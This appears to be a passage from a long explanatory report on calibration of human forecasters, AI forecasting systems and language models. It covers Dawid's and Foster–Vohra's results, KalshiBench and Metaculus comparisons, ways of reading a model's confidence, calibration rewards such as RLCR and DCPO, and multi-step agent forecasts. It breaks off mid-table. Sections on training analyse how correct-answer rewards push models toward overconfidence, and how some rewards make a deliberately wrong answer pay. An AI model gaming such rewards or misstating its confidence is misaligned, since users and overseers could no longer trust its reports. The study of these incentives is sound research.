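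Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the difference between tomorrow's outcome (1 or 0) and tomorrow's forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever happened in the past. The running total of these differences therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings over a series of fair bets. It rises and falls, but it grows more slowly than the number of days, so the average difference shrinks to zero. The argument still works if we count only some of the days, as long as the rule for choosing them uses only information available beforehand. For example, we could count only days with a forecast near 30%, or only days that follow a rainy one, but not only the days that turn out dry.

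A coherent forecaster is thus certain of being calibrated in the long run on every such selection, which Dawid found disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and the maximum has exceeded it on 80% of days so far. Any sensible person would suspect a bias and adjust, but a coherent forecaster must treat the run as a coincidence. The forecasts already took the past record into account, so correcting them for past miscalibration would be incoherent.

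The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. He pointed out that coherence is a very weak demand, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. No finite run of data can contradict a claim about the infinite long run either. Dawid had hoped for a prior that stays calibrated whatever the data turn out to be, but Oakes (1985) proved that none exists.

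An agent's conviction that it is calibrated is therefore no evidence that it is. The boxes agent that believes its sensor is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, is as sure of its calibration as an agent with a correct model. Actual miscalibration, however, is good evidence against the agent's model of the world. Dawid shows that forecasts will almost certainly become calibrated if the forecaster's model includes the process that generates the data and the prior doesn't rule that process out. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts independent trials with an unknown success rate and starts with every rate equally likely. After r successes in n trials, the forecaster gives the next success a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.67 after seven successes in ten trials, and it approaches the true rate as trials accumulate. A boxes agent would correct itself in the same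 way if it treated the sensor's accuracy as unknown and could open the boxes afterwards.

### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, asked whether a forecaster who knows nothing can still be calibrated. They treated forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can win by working out each forecast in advance, then making it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

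If the forecaster can pick forecasts at random, and the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the pick, the forecaster can bring forecasts and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together. Suppose, for example, that it has rained on 60% of the days with a forecast of 45%, and on only 40% of an equal number of days with a forecast of 55%. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasting 45% and 55%. If it rains, a forecast of 55% improves the record of the 55% group, while a forecast of 45% worsens that of the 45% group. If it stays dry, the effects reverse. The expected improvement and the expected damage therefore cancel whatever the opponent does (groups of different sizes or with different errors need a biased coin). The total error then grows only through random fluctuation, more slowly than the number of days, so the error per day shrinks.

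The lowest forecast cannot have been followed by too little rain, nor the highest by too much. The forecaster can therefore always find either a single forecast whose record is already good or two neighbouring forecasts, the lower followed by too much rain and the higher by too little. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that this guarantee holds even when the forecaster is predicting an opponent's behaviour.

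The method never uses information about the weather. Good calibration over a long series is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the events. Checking calibration on selected days, as Dawid allows, is a harder test. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days but not over the days that follow rain, when it never rains. This is the same remedy as grouping claims by evidence. The Brier score also reveals ignorance, because an ignorant forecaster's resolution may be close to zero.

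The theorem's method works only over many repetitions, and the forecaster must learn each outcome before making later forecasts. An agent that answers 300 questions in one batch therefore cannot use it.

### Human records

Weather forecasters work under nearly ideal conditions for calibration, because they make similar forecasts every day and soon learn what happened. A 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, cited by Dawid, found that experienced forecasters' probabilities of rain were, on the whole, well calibrated. Other research from that year found some poorly calibrated responses when people judged other kinds of questions.

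Entrants in forecasting tournaments predict elections, wars, prices and company announcements, and may wait months for the outcomes. The tournaments rank entrants by score, and the researchers who ran one large series called the most accurate "superforecasters". This group stood out partly for its resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that will not. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

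Superforecasters' Brier scores depend heavily on the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports a score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of automatically updated questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) quotes 0.15 to 0.20 from earlier literature, along with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 to 0.05. The gap between 0.081 and 0.20 need not reflect any difference in skill, so neither figure can be fairly compared with the score of a model that answered other questions.

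### KalshiBench

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The results reported in December 2025 cover five models on 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. About 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so an agent that always forecast a 40% chance of "yes" would get a Brier score of about 0.24.

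| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 0.395 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. The bins that Nel published make it possible to split its score approximately:

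0.020 − 0.034 + 0.241 = 0.227

Miscalibration thus offset more than half of the model's gain from resolution. Some of this miscalibration is noise, since with 300 questions in ten bins, chance alone adds about 0.007 to the reliability term. A perfectly calibrated model making the same forecasts would also have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, half the reported figure.

The results for the other models have a more serious problem. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" should have given a figure below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once. It probably reported its confidence in its own answer, so the calculation treated "no, 90%" as a 90% chance of "yes". If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%. That is still clear overconfidence, but the 15-point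 gap is much smaller than the ECE of 0.395 suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a milder mismatch, with 204 answers of "no" and 42 figures below 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the counts nearly agree, at 191 and 177.

Part of its lead may therefore come from following the format instructions. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration is also doubtful, because it relies on GPT-5.2's figures.

### AI systems and expert forecasters in 2026

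The models on KalshiBench worked from a question and a description. The strongest AI forecasters are now larger systems that search for news, run several models and combine their forecasts. By the second half of 2026, these systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters.

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides the clearest evidence, because people and AI systems answer the same questions there in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using points based on the logarithmic score. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the bots 1.25 points per question behind the professionals over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The summer results, published on 1 December, were closer still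 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, people kept an edge, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals. In September, an AI system took first place for the first time in the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone.

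Results from ForecastBench are similar, but the evidence is weaker. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that they and the newest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with people who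 had stopped competing two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A high score on ForecastBench's market questions may not reflect an agent's own skill, because entrants are given the current market price. An agent that copies the price matches the market's calibration and resolution. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested which entrants had done better than the price. By 11 August ForecastBench had evaluated 527 forecasters, and 442 had scored worse than the price. None had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

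Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a similar baseline with no language model. It took the market price where there was one, and historical frequencies for questions about data series. Murphy's agent keeps a written summary of its evidence alongside a probability. On 400 past questions, it scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, against 69.9 for the baseline. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Of the four systems compared, only Murphy's agent had a significant overall advantage. Its lead on market questions alone was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance, so the strongest evidence that the agent adds information comes from the data series, where the baseline had no market price to use. Murphy also found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, which is a strong reason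 to compare two forecasters only on questions both have answered.

All these comparisons use total scores. Two forecasters with the same total can differ in calibration, because better resolution can offset worse reliability. Equal scores therefore do not show that AI systems are now as well calibrated as superforecasters. The results also may not extend to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and that their long-range forecasts remain largely untested.

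It also describes how both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did. One miss is compatible with perfect calibration, since events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty. Several misses would normally count heavily against a forecaster, but these may have a common cause. If so, a calibration measure that treats the questions as independent will overstate how much evidence the misses provide.

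## Calibration measures for language models

A language model answering an ordinary question usually doesn't state a numerical confidence, as entrants in forecasting tournaments must. An evaluator can estimate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words as it writes, a number it states on request, the hedges it uses, or the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question. These measures often differ for the same answer, and training can change one without changing the others.

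### Where to read confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, this method puts the model's confidence at 0.72. The evaluator doesn't have to ask the model how confident it is, but does need access to the probabilities, which many companies withhold. The method also measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the claim, because the claim's probability is split between wordings such as "Vienna" and "the city of Vienna". It is less reliable for models that reason in writing before they answer, as Damani, Puri and colleagues found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Such a model has usually chosen an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the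 answer's tokens get a high probability however doubtful the reasoning was.

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wording problem by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. The model's confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

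Researchers can ask any model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to answer each multiple-choice question and give a probability from 0 to 100. A user could also see this number. But the number is itself text, and the researchers accept that it may reflect the phrasing of the prompt or the model's habits in following instructions. In KalshiBench, some models seem to have misunderstood which probability to report, which can badly distort a calibration error.

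Most users never ask for a number and judge a model's confidence from phrases such as "it is certain that" or "possibly". To measure the confidence that wording conveys, an evaluator needs a scale that turns it into numbers. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained models to predict the ratings. One rater's scores typically correlated at about 0.7 with the group's average, so the same sentence sounds more certain to some readers than to others. Such a scale measures how confident the model sounds, which may differ from its actual confidence.

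The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers are Vienna, the measured confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It can also overstate confidence in a reasonable guess. After one "red" reading from the noisy sensor, an ideal reasoner asked for the more likely colour would answer "red" ten times out of ten, although the evidence-based posterior is only 0.80. Agreement is a good estimate of belief only if the model gives each answer about as often as the probability it assigns to that answer.

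### Different errors from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It states a confidence of 0.9 every time, so its ECE is 0.20. When the evaluator repeats the questions, the model gives the same answer every time on 50 of them, of which it got 45 right, and gives its original answer only half the time on the other 50, of which it got 25 right. Measured by agreement, the ECE is

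0.5 × |0.90 − 1.00| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.05

The answers are identical, but one reading makes the model look four times as badly calibrated as the other.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found such a gap in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.311 from token probabilities and 0.435 from stated numbers. Asking for a number also changed some answers and lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 46.4%, but this 2.6-point drop is too small to explain the 12-point difference in ECE.

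Two readings of a model's confidence can also have the same ECE but differ in how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. For one of the models that Damani and colleagues trained, token probabilities and stated confidence had ECEs of 0.36 and 0.37, but AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.50. Both readings were far too high on average, but the token probabilities tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones.

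A well-calibrated model can still be poor at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. This loss of correct answers becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, well above any value they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

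### Faithful expression

Yona and colleagues suggest aiming instead for faithful wording, which matches the model's own uncertainty about each answer, whether or not the answer is right. A model that always states its overall success rate is calibrated but not faithful, because its uncertainty varies between answers.

Training can improve an agent's calibration while making its reports less faithful to what it believes. The boxes agent that becomes certain after one sensor reading has a calibration error of 0.20 because of that fault. Its report of "certainly red" is still faithful, since it matches the agent's belief. If training teaches the agent to write "80%" without repairing the fault, the calibration error falls to zero, but the report no longer matches the agent's internal certainty. The "80%" report is better for a user deciding whether to rely on the answer, though an engineer looking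 for the fault would learn more from "certainly red".

Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can remove them. The boxes agent's behavior suggests that this is too pessimistic, because a record of past successes is enough to correct its confidence. Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness on the grounds that it is feasible. A model may be unable to tell which of its answers are false, but it already contains information about its own uncertainty.

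Measuring internal uncertainty is still a problem. Yona and colleagues interpret "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. By this standard, an ideal reasoner with one "red" reading should say it is confident, because it would answer "red" every time. "Probably red" would count as too cautious. A low faithfulness score may therefore result from a poor measure of the model's internal uncertainty.

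Older models did badly on tests of faithfulness. In 2024, Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge political statements and found only a weak correlation between how assertive its explanations sounded to people and its internal certainty. The explanations remained assertive even when its certainty was low.

### Training on correct answers

Developers improve a model's reasoning partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and a program checks each final answer, usually giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

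A model can earn more under this scheme by becoming overconfident. Suppose it answers "red" with probability r after one "red" reading. Its expected reward is

0.80r + 0.20(1 − r) = 0.20 + 0.60r

The model's average reward is 0.68 if r matches the evidence at 0.80, and 0.80 if the model answers "red" every time. Training therefore pushes the token probability for "red" towards 1, while the success rate for that answer stays at 0.80.

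Ma and colleagues make a more general argument from the expected reward, which for any one question is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses. They infer that the best possible model puts all its probability on a single correct response, but a model that divides its probability between two correct responses earns just as much. The reward does favour removing all probability from wrong responses, and it does nothing to preserve variety among the correct ones. Certainty is harmless on questions that the model has learned to answer, but they argue that it carries over to similar questions where the same response is wrong.

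The argument applies to token probabilities. A confidence number the model states has no effect on the reward, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages "100%", and only experiments can show how training affects that number.

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct answers, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its ECE still improved, from 0.311 to 0.248 by token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 by stated numbers, because its accuracy rose by 11 points. They argue that overconfidence grew anyway, using a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure fell for stated numbers but rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. By their own formula, it can never exceed the ECE, so they must have calculated it differently. The loss of resolution is clearer, since the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token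 probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated numbers.

Training a model on its own correct solutions, without a numerical reward, could have a similar effect, since the training data contains none of its wrong solutions. Yeom and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. One model's ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.273, but the ECE of two larger models hardly changed. To fix this, they kept the wrong solutions and trained the model to answer "no" when asked whether they were correct. This reduced the first model's ECE to 0.137, but it made the smallest models worse.

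### Rewards for calibration

Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.01 at 0.1. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

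p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is q = p, which gives an expected score of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

A reward can easily lack this second property. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), so a model that is 60% sure gets −0.24 on average. It could instead get zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit.

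To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
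|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers only, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correct answers only, the model's ECE equals its error rate on both kinds of question, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence every time. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Isha Puri, one of the lead researchers, says that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. Her claim fits the results on the other datasets, but on HotpotQA ECE fell because accuracy rose.

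RLCR brought a large improvement on both. Most of it came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while adding an analysis to the ordinary model only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second model that rates confidence did equally well and had a higher AUROC. The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The 0.03 on HotpotQA does not show that confidence fell when paragraphs were missing, because showing this would require measuring the error separately for each level of evidence.

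Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward lowers accuracy. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer of its high-confidence responses, but if those are more often correct, accuracy falls too. Their alternative, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the stated confidence, so that neither affects the other. In their tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. This comparison doesn't clearly show how much RLCR lowers accuracy, because ordinary training reached only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence.

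DCPO has a theoretical weakness of its own, which is that it can reward overconfidence. It rewards the model for a small absolute distance between its stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the current attempt's success and the success rate of several attempts at the same problem. If the two have equal weight and the success rate is 0.80, the target is 0.90 for a correct attempt and 0.40 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which attempts are correct then does best by stating 0.90, even though only 80% of its attempts are correct.

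In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues compared 13 rewards on small models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They concluded that a safe reward must be proper, must increase with confidence when the answer is right and decrease with confidence when it is wrong, and must have a best expected value that rises with the probability p of being right. RLCR meets all these conditions. Doubling its Brier penalty violates the last one, because the best expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative below p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at a hard question. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, this happens below about p = 0.65.

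The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, the model they tested most widely, on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

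The double penalty reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the new wrong answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, which a user might well prefer to a guess.

The theory describes incentives and does not reliably predict what a model will learn. The double penalty made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A different reward that meets all the conditions still lowered accuracy on the easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence, and the trained models' errors mostly shifted in the intended direction.

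### Recent models

Calibration figures for the leading models vary widely between tests. In September 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answering questions as an agent. In one condition, the model gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were correct. In the "buried evidence" condition, 22 of its 26 wrong answers had a confidence of 90 or more, so a user who checked only the answers below 90 would have caught four errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores.

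Earlier models did better on ConfidenceBench, which has 200 private questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Guessing every answer with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the two leading scores are equal to three decimal places, and a Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. The human score of 0.105 comes from a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence of how people in general would score.

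*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed more at the highest confidence level, which matters to anyone who accepts only the most confident answers. The error there was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.2 did much worse on KalshiBench, which is further reason to suspect that its answers there were in the wrong format.

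The largest errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can't be compared directly with an ECE. When the exam was first published, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80 points. In late November 2026, the leading model had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51, close to the 54 it would get if it claimed certainty on every question. Another model had almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of only 20, so hard questions do not inevitably make models overconfident.

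The way the organisers chose the questions also exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or did no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. The effect is probably weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions.

### Agents that do not write

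A robot that sorts boxes cannot hedge in words, and it can state a numerical confidence only if its builders give it an output for one. They can then train that output with the RLCR reward, because the proof for that reward does not depend on language. They can also read the probabilities the robot assigns to its actions, or run it many times from the same evidence record and count how often it makes the same choice.

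These last two readings have the weakness described above. A robot trained only on success will learn to name one colour every time, even for an unreadable box, if the task requires an answer. Its choice has a probability near 1 and never varies, just as it does for a box with two agreeing readings.

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning contain a better source, the critic, which predicts future reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, its prediction is a probability of success. A well-trained critic would give about 0.50 for the unreadable box and 0.94 for the box with two agreeing readings, even though the robot names a colour without hesitation in both cases.

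## Calibration over a multi-step task

A critic makes a new prediction after every action, and evaluators can ask a language model to do the same. This produces many confidence figures for a single task, but they are harder to interpret than confidence figures for separate questions. One mistake often leads to another, so the steps are not independent tests of the agent. The agent also gains evidence as it works, so its confidence should change. If it is still in training, its skill changes during the measurement too, and the early results no longer reflect its current skill.

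### From steps to tasks

Suppose a task has two steps, the agent needs to get both right, and each succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that states 0.90 before each step is perfectly calibrated about the steps, but this doesn't tell us how often it completes the task. If both steps always fail in the same runs, for instance because the agent misread the instructions, it completes 90% of runs. If the failures never coincide, each step ruins a different 10% of runs, and the agent completes 80%. If they are independent, the figure is 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. In general,

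P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the steps and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Here this comes to 0.81 + 0.09ρ, and ρ can lie anywhere between −0.11 and 1. With ten such steps, the agent could complete anything from none of the runs to 90% of them, and independence would give 35%.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps is therefore unreliable. The result is always correct only if each rate is conditional, counting only runs in which all earlier steps succeeded. Lin and colleagues measured the difference in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, counting a step as correct if it took the agent no further from the goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the ordinary success rates of the first 20 steps multiplied to 49%, but the true chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures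 were 14% and 27%. The true chance was higher because mistakes clustered in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

Multiplying the confidences for single steps also magnifies overconfidence. An agent that states 95% confidence in each of four independent steps, but gets 85% of such steps right, is 10 points too confident about each step and 29 points too confident about the task (81% confidence against a 52% success rate). When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, its ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single answers distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

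Some steps have no effect on the result. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learned by copying people who opened and closed an empty gripper at random. The robot is very unsure which gripper action to take, but neither choice affects its success. Conversely, a plan can be hopeless even when every step works as planned. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose tools keep returning valid responses that never supply the evidence the task requires.

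### Forecasts of the final result

Evaluators can avoid these problems by asking the agent, at each step, for the probability that the whole task will succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues evaluate such forecasts with a sequential Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score computed separately for each step, with the final result of the task as the outcome. The best possible forecast is the probability of success given everything observed so far. In reinforcement learning, this is the value function, which the critic in the previous section predicts.

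Suppose an agent will read one box twice with the noisy sensor and then name the ball's colour. Before the first reading, it should give "red" a probability of 0.50 but its own eventual success a probability of 0.80. The two readings will agree 68% of the time, and the agent will be right in 94% of those cases. When they disagree, it will have to guess. Its forecast of success is still 0.80 after one reading. After the second, the forecast rises to 0.94 if the readings agree and falls to 0.50 if they don't. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated throughout, but the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.12 after the second reading, because the agent can then tell likely successes from guesses.

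The two possible final forecasts, weighted by how often they occur, average 0.80. A good forecaster should always expect its next forecast to equal its present one on average. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use this property to train predictors of whether a robot will succeed. They train each forecast to match the next one, and only the last to match the result. On tasks the predictor had not seen, this improved the Brier score of one design in five of six settings. On a real robot arm, the score improved from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of those runs succeeded, so a constant forecast of 0.50 would have scored 0.25, better than the original predictor.

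The probabilities that a robot assigns to its actions can help predict success if a predictor is trained to relate them to outcomes. For OpenVLA, a robot-control model, simple summaries of these probabilities had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on unseen tasks in a simulator, close to chance. A predictor trained on the results of whole tasks reached 0.73 using the same probabilities.

### Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE

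To measure calibration separately from resolution, Lin and colleagues propose the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE). The evaluator chooses checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as "every step", and pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the final result of that run. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE, with checkpoints in place of claims:

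TC-ECE = Σ (kₘ / K) × |successₘ − forecastₘ|

Here K is the total number of checkpoints across all runs, kₘ is the number whose forecasts fall in bin m, successₘ is the share of checkpoints in bin m that belong to successful runs, and forecastₘ is the average forecast in bin m.

Suppose 100 runs have a checkpoint at step 1, and 70 of them succeed. Fifty runs finish before step 10, all successfully. The other 50 have a second checkpoint at step 10, and 20 of them succeed. If the agent forecasts 0.60 every time, all 150 checkpoints fall in one bin, and 70 + 20 = 90 of them, or 60%, belong to successful runs. The TC-ECE is therefore zero, although the forecast is too low at step 1, where 70% of runs succeed, and too high at step 10, where 40% do.

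| Checkpoints | Forecast | Share successful | Forecast minus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Step 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The agent is overconfident at step 10 because the easy runs have already finished and it has kept the same forecast for the hard ones that remain. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at each step as well as the pooled figure. They also calculate error margins by resampling whole runs, since 50 checkpoints from one run share a single result and are not independent.

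Their other safeguard is a baseline that forecasts success from the step number alone. It must not use the run's final length, which is unknown in advance and can indicate whether the run succeeded. In one of their experiments, 77% of the runs that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

### Overconfidence late in a task

Lin and colleagues tested two models on 300 HotpotQA questions, with up to six steps per question, and two models on ALFWorld tasks, with up to 50 steps per task. At every step, the model stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. For ALFWorld, "early" in the table means the first ten steps and "late" means the last ten.

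| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
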